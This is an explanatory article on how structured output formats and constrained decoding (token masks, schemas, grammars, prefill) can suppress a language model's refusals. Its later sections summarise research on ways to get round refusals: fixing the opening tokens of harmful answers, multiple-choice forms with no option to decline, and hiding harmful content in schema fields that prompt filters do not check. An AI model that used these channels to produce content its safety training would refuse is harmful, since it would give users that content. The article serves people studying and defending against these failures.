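# How structured output formats affect a language model's ability to refuse

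## What structured output is and how models normally refuse

Structured output is language model output that has to follow a format software can parse. Developers ask for it when another program will process the answer, such as a database that stores invoice fields or a booking tool that requires a city and a date. A refusal is a response in which the model, or the company that runs it, declines a request on safety grounds. Refusals are normally written as sentences, and a program that requires specific fields has no obvious place to put them.

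A harmless request shows the difference a format makes. Suppose a gardening app passes on a user's question: the lower leaves of my tomato plant are turning yellow, what is wrong? In free text, a model might answer that overwatering is the likeliest cause, that a shortage of nitrogen looks much the same, and that it can't tell the two apart without knowing how often the user waters. The app, though, has to file the case and show a coloured card, so its developer asks for JSON, a plain-text notation for data made of named fields and their values. The answer becomes:

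```json
{
  "plant": "tomato",
  "likely_cause": "overwatering",
  "advice": "Let the top few centimetres of soil dry out before you water again."
}
```

The advice survives. The doubt has gone, and nobody decided to remove it; the form just has no field for doubt.

### Tokens, schemas and fields

A language model writes a refusal, an ordinary answer or JSON in the same way, one token at a time. A token is a short string, often a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies are large. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama-3, 151,000 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called next-token probabilities.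 A sampler picks one token according to these probabilities, the token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

A JSON schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values a JSON answer must have. The gardening app's schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "plant": {"type": "string"},
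    "likely_cause": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["overwatering", "nitrogen_shortage", "too_little_light"]
    },
    "advice": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["plant", "likely_cause", "advice"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Here `plant` and `advice` can hold any text. `likely_cause` is an enumerated field, meaning its value must be one of three listed options. All three fields are required, and an answer that omits one is invalid. The last line rules out any field the developer did not name, so the model cannot add a `comment` field.

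Providers narrow the model's options further. OpenAI's guide to the feature tells developers to mark every field as required and to disallow additional fields. To make a field effectively optional, a developer has to allow its value to be `null`, which means "no value" in JSON. The tomato schema doesn't allow `null`, so the model has to name one of three causes even when the question is about a bicycle.

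### Four levels of enforcement

"The model returns JSON" can mean quite different things, depending on who or what makes sure of it.

The loosest way to get structured output is to ask for it in the prompt, for example as JSON with certain fields. How often the model complies depends on the model and the schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports the company's own test of complicated schemas, without software to enforce the format. In that test, gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%, while gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93%. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 10,000 schemas from GitHub, Kubernetes and other real sources and tested a small open model on them with and without enforcement. The model complied least often without enforcement, and did much worse on hard schemas than on easy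 ones. That model had only about a billion parameters and both tests are old, so current models probably comply more often. For refusals, compliance rates matter less than the fact that a model working from a prompt alone can always write a plain sentence instead.

JSON mode is one step up. It guarantees that the output parses as JSON but leaves the fields open, so `{"answer": "overwatering"}` would pass and the gardening app would still break. OpenAI introduced it in 2023 and now recommends schema enforcement wherever a model supports it. Its guide warns that the developer must also ask for JSON in the prompt, because otherwise the model may emit whitespace until it reaches the length limit. JSON mode blocks ordinary text but allows whitespace before the opening brace. A model with no instruction to write JSON presumably gives the brace very little probability, so it keeps producing whitespace.

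Schema-enforced output guarantees that field names, types and enumerated values match the schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this as "structured outputs", and it raised the score on OpenAI's 2024 test from 93% to 100%. The guarantee doesn't cover the whole JSON Schema language. According to Anthropic's developer page *Structured outputs*, its API rejects schemas that set a minimum for a number or a maximum length for a string. Most of Anthropic's client libraries remove these limits from the schema, add them to the field's description for the model to read, and may check the answer afterwards. The capitalisation of enumerated values can also differ from the schema's. Geng and colleagues compared six enforcement frameworks and found that the best supported twice as many real schemas as the worst. The commercial ones covered few schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted.

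Anthropic and OpenAI constrain the model's output and also guide it towards the required format. Anthropic adds a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, that explains the format. OpenAI trained its models on schemas. The model therefore reads the format as text and is separately limited in what it can write. Either could plausibly affect whether it refuses, so it is hard to tell which is responsible when an expected refusal doesn't appear.

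At the strictest level, the caller directly specifies which strings the model may produce, using either a regular expression (a compact pattern that strings must match) or a grammar (a set of rules defining the allowed strings). OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes tools whose input must match a caller's regular expression or a grammar written in a notation called Lark. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, a manual page for a widely used open-source engine, includes a pattern for codes made of three capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, and a grammar that allows the model to reply only "yes" or "no", whatever the question.

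Tool calls can fall at several of these levels. In a tool call, the model outputs a function's name and arguments, and the developer's software runs the function. OpenAI's API always applies JSON mode to the arguments, but agreement with the function's own schema is best effort unless the developer sets the `strict` option, which turns on schema enforcement. A custom tool with a grammar belongs with the caller-supplied rules. OpenAI's newer Responses interface tries to convert each schema to strict mode by default and falls back to best effort if it can't, while the older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off. Moving the same code from one to the other can therefore unintentionally change how strictly the format is enforced.

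A separate setting controls whether the model has to call a tool. By default, the model can reply in ordinary text without calling one. If the setting is "required", the model must make at least one call.

### From schema to token mask

Schema enforcement and caller-supplied grammars both use constrained decoding, which enforces a format during generation by blocking every next token that would break it. The list of tokens allowed at each step is called the token mask. All other tokens get probability zero, and the sampler picks from the allowed ones.

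Li, Dong and colleagues define the mask exactly. Let $L$ be the set of all strings the format allows, $V$ the vocabulary and $x$ the text so far. The allowed tokens are

$$c(x) = \{\, v \in V : \text{there is a string } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L \,\}$$

A token is allowed if the text can still be completed to match the format. The definition concerns only form, so a token that leads to a false diagnosis is allowed on the same terms as one that leads to a true diagnosis.

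Computing this set directly would mean testing every token in the vocabulary at every step, and early implementations did roughly that. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, found a way to do the work in advance, which they released as the open-source library Outlines. They turn the pattern into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and rules for which characters lead from one state to another. Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". In the starting state, every token except "A" fits the pattern, so the mask blocks "A". If the sampler picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are allowed next. If it picks "1" instead, a decimal point can still follow, so the same four tokens remain allowed.

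Because the number of states is fixed, Willard and Louf can go through the vocabulary once, before generation starts, and record which tokens each state accepts. During generation, the engine tracks the current state and looks up that state's list. The average lookup time does not grow with the size of the vocabulary.

JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, and an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot keep count of how many brackets are still open. A parser can do this with a stack, adding an entry when a bracket opens and removing it when the bracket closes. Willard and Louf sketch this extension. OpenAI's 2024 announcement describes a commercial version, in which the company converts each schema into a context-free grammar, which can express nesting, prepares it ahead of time, and uses it after every token to determine which tokens are valid next. The announcement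 gives the example of a schema with one numeric field called `value`, where `{` is valid at the start but not after the model has written `{"val`.

The first request with a new schema is slow because the schema has to be compiled into a grammar. In 2024, OpenAI said the delay was under ten seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use and stops any compilation that takes more than 180 seconds.

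The mask restricts some parts of the tomato form more than others. The answer has to open with a brace, and the model has almost no choice about the field names. In `plant`, it can write almost any text. In `likely_cause`, it can only write one of three values, and once it has written "over" it has to complete "overwatering". In `advice`, it can again write freely until it closes the quotation marks. OpenAI's API produces the fields in the order of the schema, and Anthropic's does the same except that required fields come before optional ones. With this schema, the model therefore has to commit to a cause before it reaches the only field where it could explain that it isn't sure.

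Work since Outlines has mostly aimed at speed. XGrammar (2024) uses a stack-based parser and sorts the vocabulary in advance for each position in the grammar into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are always invalid, and a few whose validity depends on the stack. Only those few need a check during generation. This works well when a service keeps using the same schema, but badly for agents, programs in which a model picks among dozens or hundreds of tools that change from one request to the next. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026; a different Li and a different Dong) measured the problem by drawing random sets of tools from a pool of 1,908. None of the complete grammars could be reused for another request, but with 500 tools per request, about 96% of their parts could. Their engine reuses those parts and prepares most of the rest only when generation reaches them. On tool-calling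 formats, compilation time fell from over a second to about ten milliseconds, and generation ran within 6% of the speed of an unconstrained model. The Peking University group behind the definition above worked on the remaining checks, and its August 2026 method finds the whole mask by inspecting the parser's stack once.

In 2026, constrained decoding adds almost no delay, so speed is no longer much of a reason to leave a format unenforced. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run models on their own hardware, have XGrammar-2 built in.

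XGrammar-2 can also apply a schema to only part of the output, which matters more for refusals than its speed does. The engine can let the model write ordinary text until it opens a tag, such as the start of a tool call, then apply the schema until the call ends and return to free text. A model that declines can write its refusal as ordinary text and never open the tag. Similarly, Anthropic's grammars do not apply to the model's thinking, the reasoning some models do before they answer, so a model may decide to decline before any mask applies.

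### How refusals arise

Models refuse because of safety training, in which developers show them requests they should turn down, paired with suitable replies, and reward such replies over compliant ones. The models learn to give refusal phrases a high probability after requests like these. The phrases ("I'm sorry", "I can't help with") tend to come at the very start of the answer, and the rest of the answer mostly continues the refusal.

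A language model normally refuses by generating text token by token, with the same process and vocabulary it uses for any other answer. The sample refusal in OpenAI's 2024 announcement is typical: "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The accompanying data show 11 output tokens and a normal end of generation, just as a short ordinary answer would have.

Providers can also stop a response from outside the model. A classifier, a separate system that scores the request or the text generated so far, may flag the content and end the response. The sample code in OpenAI's guide tests for refusals and filter stops separately. In a refusal, the response carries a refusal message, along with any explanation the model wrote. In a filter stop, a content filter has halted generation because of restricted content, and the JSON may be incomplete. The distinction is less clear than the code suggests,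 because the guide's main text attributes the refusal message to the model, while a comment in the code attributes it to "the OpenAI safety system".

A model refuses by generating tokens, so the mask that enforces an output format can block its refusal. A classifier runs outside the sampling loop, so no grammar can block it, but it may have to recognise a problem in text made up of field names and one-word values.

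A model declining in free text would start its sentence with "I", but the tomato form has to start with a brace. OpenAI handles this by returning the refusal in a separate field outside the form, and Anthropic lets the refusal message override the schema. An engine that applies only the mask gives "I" a probability of zero, however likely the model had made it, and the model continues from `{`. In the gardening app, it could still put an apology in `advice`, two fields later, after it has named a cause. A form made only of enumerated fields would leave no room for an apology.

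## What a format constraint does to the probability of refusing

When a mask sets the probability of "I" to zero, the engine raises the probability of every remaining token so that the probabilities for the next token still add up to one.

### Masking and rescaling

Write $p(v \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to token $v$ after the text $x$, and $c(x)$, as before, for the set of allowed tokens. The engine first adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens:

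$$Z(x) = \sum_{v \in c(x)} p(v \mid x)$$

It then divides each allowed token's probability by this sum and sets all the others to zero:

$$q(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} p(v \mid x)\,/\,Z(x) & \text{if } v \in c(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is the allowed share, the part of the model's next-token probability that falls on tokens the mask permits. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. When the share is near 1, the model was already likely to pick an allowed token, so the mask changes almost nothing. When it is 0.01, the mask makes every allowed token a hundred times as likely, yet the output is just as well formed.

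Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A lender's software sends a model an applicant's name and asks whether the applicant is trustworthy. The form accepts only "yes" or "no". A name says nothing about trustworthiness, so the model mostly starts to decline:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a refusal | 0.90 | 0 |
| "no" | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| "yes" | 0.02 | 0.25 |
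| Anything else | 0.02 | 0 |

The total probability of the allowed tokens is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Dividing by 0.08 raises "no" from 0.06 to 0.75 and "yes" from 0.02 to 0.25. The software receives an answer even though the model had a 90% chance of declining, and if the software always takes the most likely token, every applicant whose name produces these numbers gets a "no". The mask preserves only the three-to-one ratio between "no" and "yes", and there is little reason to trust that ratio. Safety training rewards the model for declining such questions, so it probably does little to make the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sensible.

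Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured something close to the loan form on six open models. They got answers to 414 survey questions about public issues both by letting each model write freely and by taking the option letter with the highest probability as the first token. A mask that allows only those letters would give the same answer as the second method if the software always picks the likeliest token. Llama2-7b-Chat declined up to 51.4% of the questions in free text. Its letters disagreed with its text in up to 66.2% of cases, even though the letters included an option for declining. On one set of moral questions from a knowledge test, the same model refused every question in free text, but the letter method still produced answers to score. The 70-billion-parameter version refused less than 10% of the survey questions, and all of these models are now old, so the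 percentages are weak evidence about current models.

### When masking helps

The arithmetic that turns 0.06 into 0.75 is also what makes constrained decoding useful. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the format allows that answer. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed. The masked probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ is then its original probability divided by the allowed shares along the way:

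$$q(Y^*) = \frac{p(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge p(Y^*)$$

Each share is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the probability. The proof requires the correct answer to be in the allowed set, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it can fail when the constraint excludes that answer. In the loan form, the correct answer is that a name isn't enough to tell, and the mask reduces the probability of that answer from about 0.90 to zero.

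In experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, masking matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format. The tasks were maths problems and a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and all of them had answers that fit the format.

Reddy and colleagues found that the mask causes most of the loss in accuracy, nearly the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues concluded. On 500 competition maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0% correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt also described the JSON format, and 47.6% when a mask enforced it. Across six models, adding the mask lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points beyond the effect of the prompt. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Reddy and colleagues scored this comparison on the answer alone, while Nguyen and colleagues count a correct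 answer as wrong if software can't extract it. Under the second rule, a refusal written in prose is a failure, so a mask that suppresses it can only look like an improvement. Neither study included requests that a model ought to refuse, so it remains unknown whether the prompt or the mask suppresses refusals more.

### Masking is not the same as keeping the valid answers

Software can also get valid output by letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the answers that fit the format. This is conditioning on valid output, and it preserves the model's relative probabilities for the valid answers. It is usually impractical, because a strict format may rule out nearly every answer. Masking is faster, but it can give the valid answers very different relative probabilities.

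Suppose the gardening app now accepts either a diagnosis or a question back to the user. The numbers here are again invented. The model starts a diagnosis with probability 0.9, but in 99 of 100 such drafts it stops partway and writes in plain text that one sentence about yellow leaves isn't enough information. It starts a question with probability 0.1 and finishes it in the required form nine times out of ten.

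Of 1,000 unconstrained drafts, 900 start a diagnosis, and 9 of those end as valid output. The other 100 start a question, and 90 of those do. Conditioning on valid output keeps only these 99 drafts, of which 9, or about 9%, are diagnoses. A mask allows both openings, so 900 of 1,000 answers still start a diagnosis. Where the model would have broken off into plain text, the mask blocks that text and the model completes the diagnosis, so the app receives a diagnosis 90% of the time.

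So a model that would have changed course midway can't, and masking doesn't revise the opening that led there. The product formula above shows that masking divides the probability of each valid answer by the allowed shares on its path, so the answers that gain most are the ones the model was least likely to finish. The diagnoses pass through a point where the share is 0.01 and become a hundred times as likely, while the questions become only about 11% more likely.

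Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, described this bias and gave the exact correction. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely from $x$, ends up with a valid answer. Conditioning then chooses the next token with probability

$$p(v \mid x) \cdot \frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Masking replaces $h(xv)$ with 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a valid finish counts as much as a token that is certain to. In the diagnosis example, the exact rule gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or 9%, which matches the count above.

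In their own demonstration, they asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted either 00000 or any five binary digits starting with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to finish with 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same grammar for an idealised model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should come up 1 time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

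*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking and conditioning agree at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid finish. In the gardening example, the chances are 0.01 and 0.9, so the two disagree. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) reports that they also differ under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them.

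### Attempts to correct the bias

Because $h$ depends on everything the model might write later, no one can compute it exactly for a large model, so the corrections estimate it. Park and colleagues repeatedly generate answers, record how much probability the mask removed along each path, and use those records to adjust the next attempt. The estimates converge in theory, but on some of the paper's tasks the estimates had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) judges the method impractical for that reason, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method slows down when the model spreads its probability over very many invalid outputs.

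Özgü and colleagues instead train a small separate model to predict whether a completion will be valid, based on the parser's current position and the candidate token. They train it on 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar. At each step, they multiply the probability of each allowed token by the predicted chance of a valid completion. On grammars for logic formulas and database queries, this brought the output four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the language model under it, rewarding the finished answer as a whole.

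Conditioning would not bring back a refusal that the format has no room for. In the loan form, it gives 75% "no" and 25% "yes", the same as masking, provided the model is equally likely to stop after either word. For a request the model ought to refuse, conditioning could be worse than masking, because it keeps only the drafts that completed the form, and in those the model didn't refuse. Conditioning did well in the gardening example because the app accepted a question as a valid answer.

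### The blocked end of the answer

A format constraint that prevents a model from writing a refusal can also prevent it from stopping early. A model stops by generating a special end-of-answer token, and the mask covers that token along with the rest of the vocabulary. *Attention Meets Reachability* defines a valid output as text that matches the format followed by the end token. Under this definition, the mask allows the end token only when the text so far is already a complete answer in the required format.

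The loan form accepts only "yes" or "no", so the mask blocks the end token at the first step and the model can't return an empty answer. In the tomato form from the previous section, the mask blocks the end token until the last closing brace, so a model that would have stopped after naming the plant also has to supply a cause and some advice.

The mask can also force an answer to end. In the loan form, the only token allowed after "no" is the end token. The model may have put most of its probability on a comma, which would have led to "no, but a name tells you nothing about this". The mask removes the comma and gives the end token probability 1, so the model can neither refuse nor qualify its answer.

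A mask guarantees a valid answer only if the model finishes writing it. In one set of runs by Reddy and colleagues, four masked models kept to the format in only 90.8% to 98% of their answers. They don't explain the failures, but the length limit is a likely cause, since a model that can't stop early may keep writing inside a text field until the server cuts it off.

### The allowed share as a warning signal

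In the loan example, the allowed share was 0.08, so the model had put 92% of its probability on tokens the form doesn't accept. An engine has both the probabilities and the mask at every step, so it could log the share with little extra computation. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can compute the share itself, but a customer of a commercial API depends on what the provider reports. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's did not give customers the full next-token distribution.

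The best evidence for the share as a signal comes from maths. Reddy and colleagues added up the logarithms of the allowed shares over each answer and found a correlation of 0.71 between the total and whether the answer was correct. They caution that the total measures how far the mask distorted the output, not correctness directly. In their test, using it to choose among five drafts gave fewer correct answers than a majority vote (47.0% against 50.0% for one model, 35.2% against 39.4% for another). They did not test the total on refusals.

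A low allowed share also has many harmless causes. For example, chat models often begin with a few friendly words. When Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return JSON, most of the first token's probability was on openings such as "Ok", and the allowed share was close to zero for the early tokens, even though the question gives no reason to refuse. Under the mask, the model answered 27 instead of 14. Wang and colleagues list "Sure" as another opening that makes first-token probabilities misleading.

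Number formats can trigger the same warning. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, asked small models to extract prices from a receipt. The schema required bare numbers, but two of the models wrote the prices as text, with "4.98" in quotation marks or with a dollar sign. The mask blocked the tokens these models preferred, so the share of probability on allowed tokens was presumably low, yet their accuracy on the task rose from 0 to 100%.

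Recording which tokens the mask blocked, as well as their total probability, would help. If the allowed tokens had a share of only 0.08, the appropriate response depends on whether the rest was on "I'm sorry" or "Sure". Comparing each request with ordinary requests to the same schema should also remove some false alarms, because a schema that differs from the model's usual output will produce low shares for ordinary requests too. Both ideas follow from the mechanism but still need testing.

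The signal would miss some refusals too. In the gardening example, the share at the first token is 1, because the mask allows both openings. It falls to 0.01 only when the model tries to break off, so a monitor that reads only the first token would miss the refusal. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives a similar warning about judging instruction-tuned models by their first token alone. A model that writes its refusal inside a free-text field such as `advice` never leaves the format, so the share can stay high throughout.

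Uncertainty is an obvious alternative to the allowed share, and researchers already use it in other kinds of constrained output. *WIDE* (2026) deals with search systems in which the model must generate the identifier of an existing item, even when the query gives it too little information to choose one. It measures the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the probability is spread out, and widens the set of candidates when entropy rises. Entropy would not flag the loan example, because the model is quite certain about declining. If each row of the loan table were a single token, the entropy would be 0.61 bits before the mask and 0.81 bits after it. Masking often lowers entropy instead, as it consistently did in the recommendation task in *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), making the output look more certain than the model had been.

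Any threshold would need tuning on ordinary traffic. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a related monitor, based on token log-probabilities, for catching models stuck in a loop. On synthetic data, it raised an alarm on 63% of healthy outputs and caught only 42% of the confident loops. Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms for refusals, because they are rare in most business software. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 deserves a refusal and that 5% of ordinary requests produce a low share for harmless reasons. A monitor that catches every real case would then raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. At that rate, it makes little sense to block every flagged request, but sending it to the model again without the format and reading the reply would take little extra work.

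## Five ways a required format can lose a refusal

A lost refusal looks like an ordinary answer. The JSON parses and every required field has a value, so the software processes it normally. Usually someone notices the problem only when they read the answers and wonder why the model didn't decline one of them. Five different faults can produce this same output, and fixing one often doesn't fix another.

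Sometimes the model would not have refused in any format. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *The refusal in the API is always null*, a developer who wanted to test refusal handling asked for the title, keywords and summary of a text about a dangerous subject. The model filled in the form, and another user replied that the model was neither instructing anyone nor producing the content. Models also answer many questions they should decline because no answer is possible. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) put such questions to 11 models, 50 per test condition, and got essentially no plain refusals, although the models' internal activity often indicated that something was wrong. The internal pattern for "this is impossible" had almost nothing in common with the pattern for safety refusals (a similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means identical). Before blaming a format,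 it helps to send the same request in free text a few times, because if the model answers there too, the format isn't at fault.

### The format has no valid way to decline

The plainest case is the loan form, where the mask turns a likely refusal into a "no".

A required format can lose a refusal without anyone intending it. In the forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer got back a form filled with default values such as 1970. A reply pointed out that the request contained no user message or task, so the model had nothing to extract. The form had no field for indicating this, and the result looked the same as a real record. The reply suggested adding a second permitted shape to the schema for reporting insufficient information.

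Each of these answers looks fine on its own in the logs, with a normal end of generation and no refusal message. The problem shows when many unrelated inputs get the same date, first option or round number. Apologies inside text fields are another sign. If the operator records the allowed share, it should drop sharply at the affected field.

Garbled text can also be a sign of a lost refusal. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, for ACM CCS 2026) discusses a defence that trains a model to end its answer once harmful content starts to form. Because a grammar blocks the end token, the model's attempt to stop produces degraded text instead. A text field that trails off into repetition may therefore be a blocked refusal, or it may come from a weak model struggling with a hard schema.

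Reading the schema is usually enough to confirm this cause. If any required field has no value that means "no answer given", the form can lose refusals, even if it hasn't yet.

### The format lies outside what safety training covered

Most of the requests and refusals a model sees in safety training are written as prose. A request to fill in a form is less like those examples, so the learned habit of refusing may be weaker. The model can then fail to refuse even when no mask prevents it from writing "I can't help with that."

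Zhang and colleagues measured this most directly. They gave one harmful request to Phi-3.5-MoE, an open Microsoft model, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens that began its answer, sorted into refusals, safe text and harmful text. Refusals had nearly all the probability when the researchers asked directly, but their share fell by about half when JSON was required.

This result comes from one model and one case. The experiment also made its changes in sequence, and if each step kept the previous ones, the JSON step also included a short opening fixed by the caller. That opening had barely changed the refusal probability by itself, but the two together might do more than either alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training artificially raises the probability of refusal tokens, and that a format outside the training examples lets the probabilities drift back towards what they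 were before. The drop fits that explanation, but it would fit others too, and they didn't check what the model's safety training had contained.

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a related change on 14 models, also made entirely in the prompt. They asked harmful questions either in open form or as multiple choice with no option to decline. On their Chinese questions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the open questions and 31.0% of the multiple-choice questions that also asked for a reason. No mask stopped it from refusing in either case.

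They then added an option to refuse, which helps to separate this cause from a missing way to decline:

| Model (English questions) | Harmful answers, no refusal option | Harmful answers, refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

GPT-4o's failures to refuse came mostly from the missing decline option. It could have refused in its own words, but it behaved as if the listed answers were the only ones available. So a form without a decline value can weaken refusals through the prompt alone, before any mask applies. Adding a decline value did not fix the problem for Llama-3.1-8B, which picked it in only 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%.

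Even for GPT-4o, the missing option may not fully explain the harmful answers. When Chen and colleagues deleted all the options and kept the instruction to answer and explain, its harmful answers fell from 31.0% to 8.7%, still well above the 1.0% for an open question. How the task was phrased seems to have mattered too. Chen and colleagues caution that their prompts differ in several ways at once and don't isolate a single cause. Both models in the table date from 2024.

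An ordinary developer can run into this just by asking for JSON, and the end user whose request gets past the refusal may not know that a form is involved. If the refusal probability has fallen from nearly 1 to about one half, the logs will show identical requests sometimes getting a refusal and sometimes a completed form, at least where the software samples its tokens. A mask that allows no refusal produces a completed form every time.

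### Text fixed by the caller enters the answer

A caller can write part of the model's answer, usually the start (called prefill), and the model continues from it much as it would from its own words. If the gardening app starts every answer with "The cause is", the model will very probably name a cause, because that is how such sentences continue.

A format also fixes some of the answer's text. When the model starts writing the value of `likely_cause`, the answer already contains that field name, which presupposes that there is a likely cause.

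Openings matter this much because safety training seems to act mostly on them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) studied two small open models, Llama-2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. It compared the base version of each model, before safety training, with the chat version, after it. Both versions received 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

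Llama-2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" to continue. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

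To see whether that is in fact what training had done, they compared the two versions of each model token by token along a set of harmful answers. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to the request $x$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

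Here $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. $D_k$ is zero when both versions give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after them, where the chat model's probabilities were close to those of a model with no safety training.

An extreme case shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

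$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0, and the model looks safe in any test that lets it write its own opening. But if the caller supplies $h_1$, only the second factor is left. When Qi and colleagues fixed the first tokens of harmful answers, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2's chat model rose from almost zero to 42.1% with five tokens fixed, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty.

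They trace the pattern to training. People who write example refusals don't start with a harmful sentence and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model wrote itself, so once the model always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening and is almost never penalized for continuing one.

A later theoretical paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), argues that any training which predicts text token by token favours early positions, because an early token influences every later prediction and so receives learning signals from all of them, while a late token receives little signal beyond its own. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that two common kinds of safety training mainly change the early tokens and leave intact the base model's ability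 to continue a long opening.

Other results limit this finding, because the depth of the effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. The average over three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding what to do. Its differences from the version without safety training were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first tokens. In structured output, such a model should hold up better against a fixed opening. But a schema whose first field is the answer may leave it no room to write the assessment, unless it does so in a thinking stage that the grammar doesn't cover.

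The model may also continue a harmful answer even though its internal activity indicates the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, the activity at those tokens showed whether the content was harmful, and showed it more clearly the longer the answer had run. The activity at the answer's own tokens showed this much less clearly.

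Applying Qi and colleagues' result to JSON is an inference. They made the model start with the opening words of a harmful answer, and a brace with a field name is a much weaker push toward complying. In the Phi-3.5-MoE case, even a short opening that agreed to the request had very little effect on its own.

Developers prefill fixed text to make a model skip the small talk, and malicious callers use prefill too. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefill, but the company has since withdrawn it for its newer models. Some APIs return only the text the model added, so logged answers often seem to start mid-sentence. Someone reading only the response would think the model volunteered the content, so the request log has to keep the fixed text as well.

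### Harmful content sits in the schema

The caller writes the schema, and its field names, descriptions and allowed values can all carry meaning. The model may read this text or have to reproduce it, but a filter that checks only the user's message does not cover it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the conversation and the format rules as two channels into the model, and most safety tools check only the conversation. In their tests on nine models, a prompt filter did not change how often harmful requests placed in the schema succeeded. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, and say they can't see what defences either company has since added.

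This cause overlaps with fixed text, because wording from the schema can end up in the answer. With fixed text, the model's own refusal fails. Here the filter fails too, before the model has written anything.

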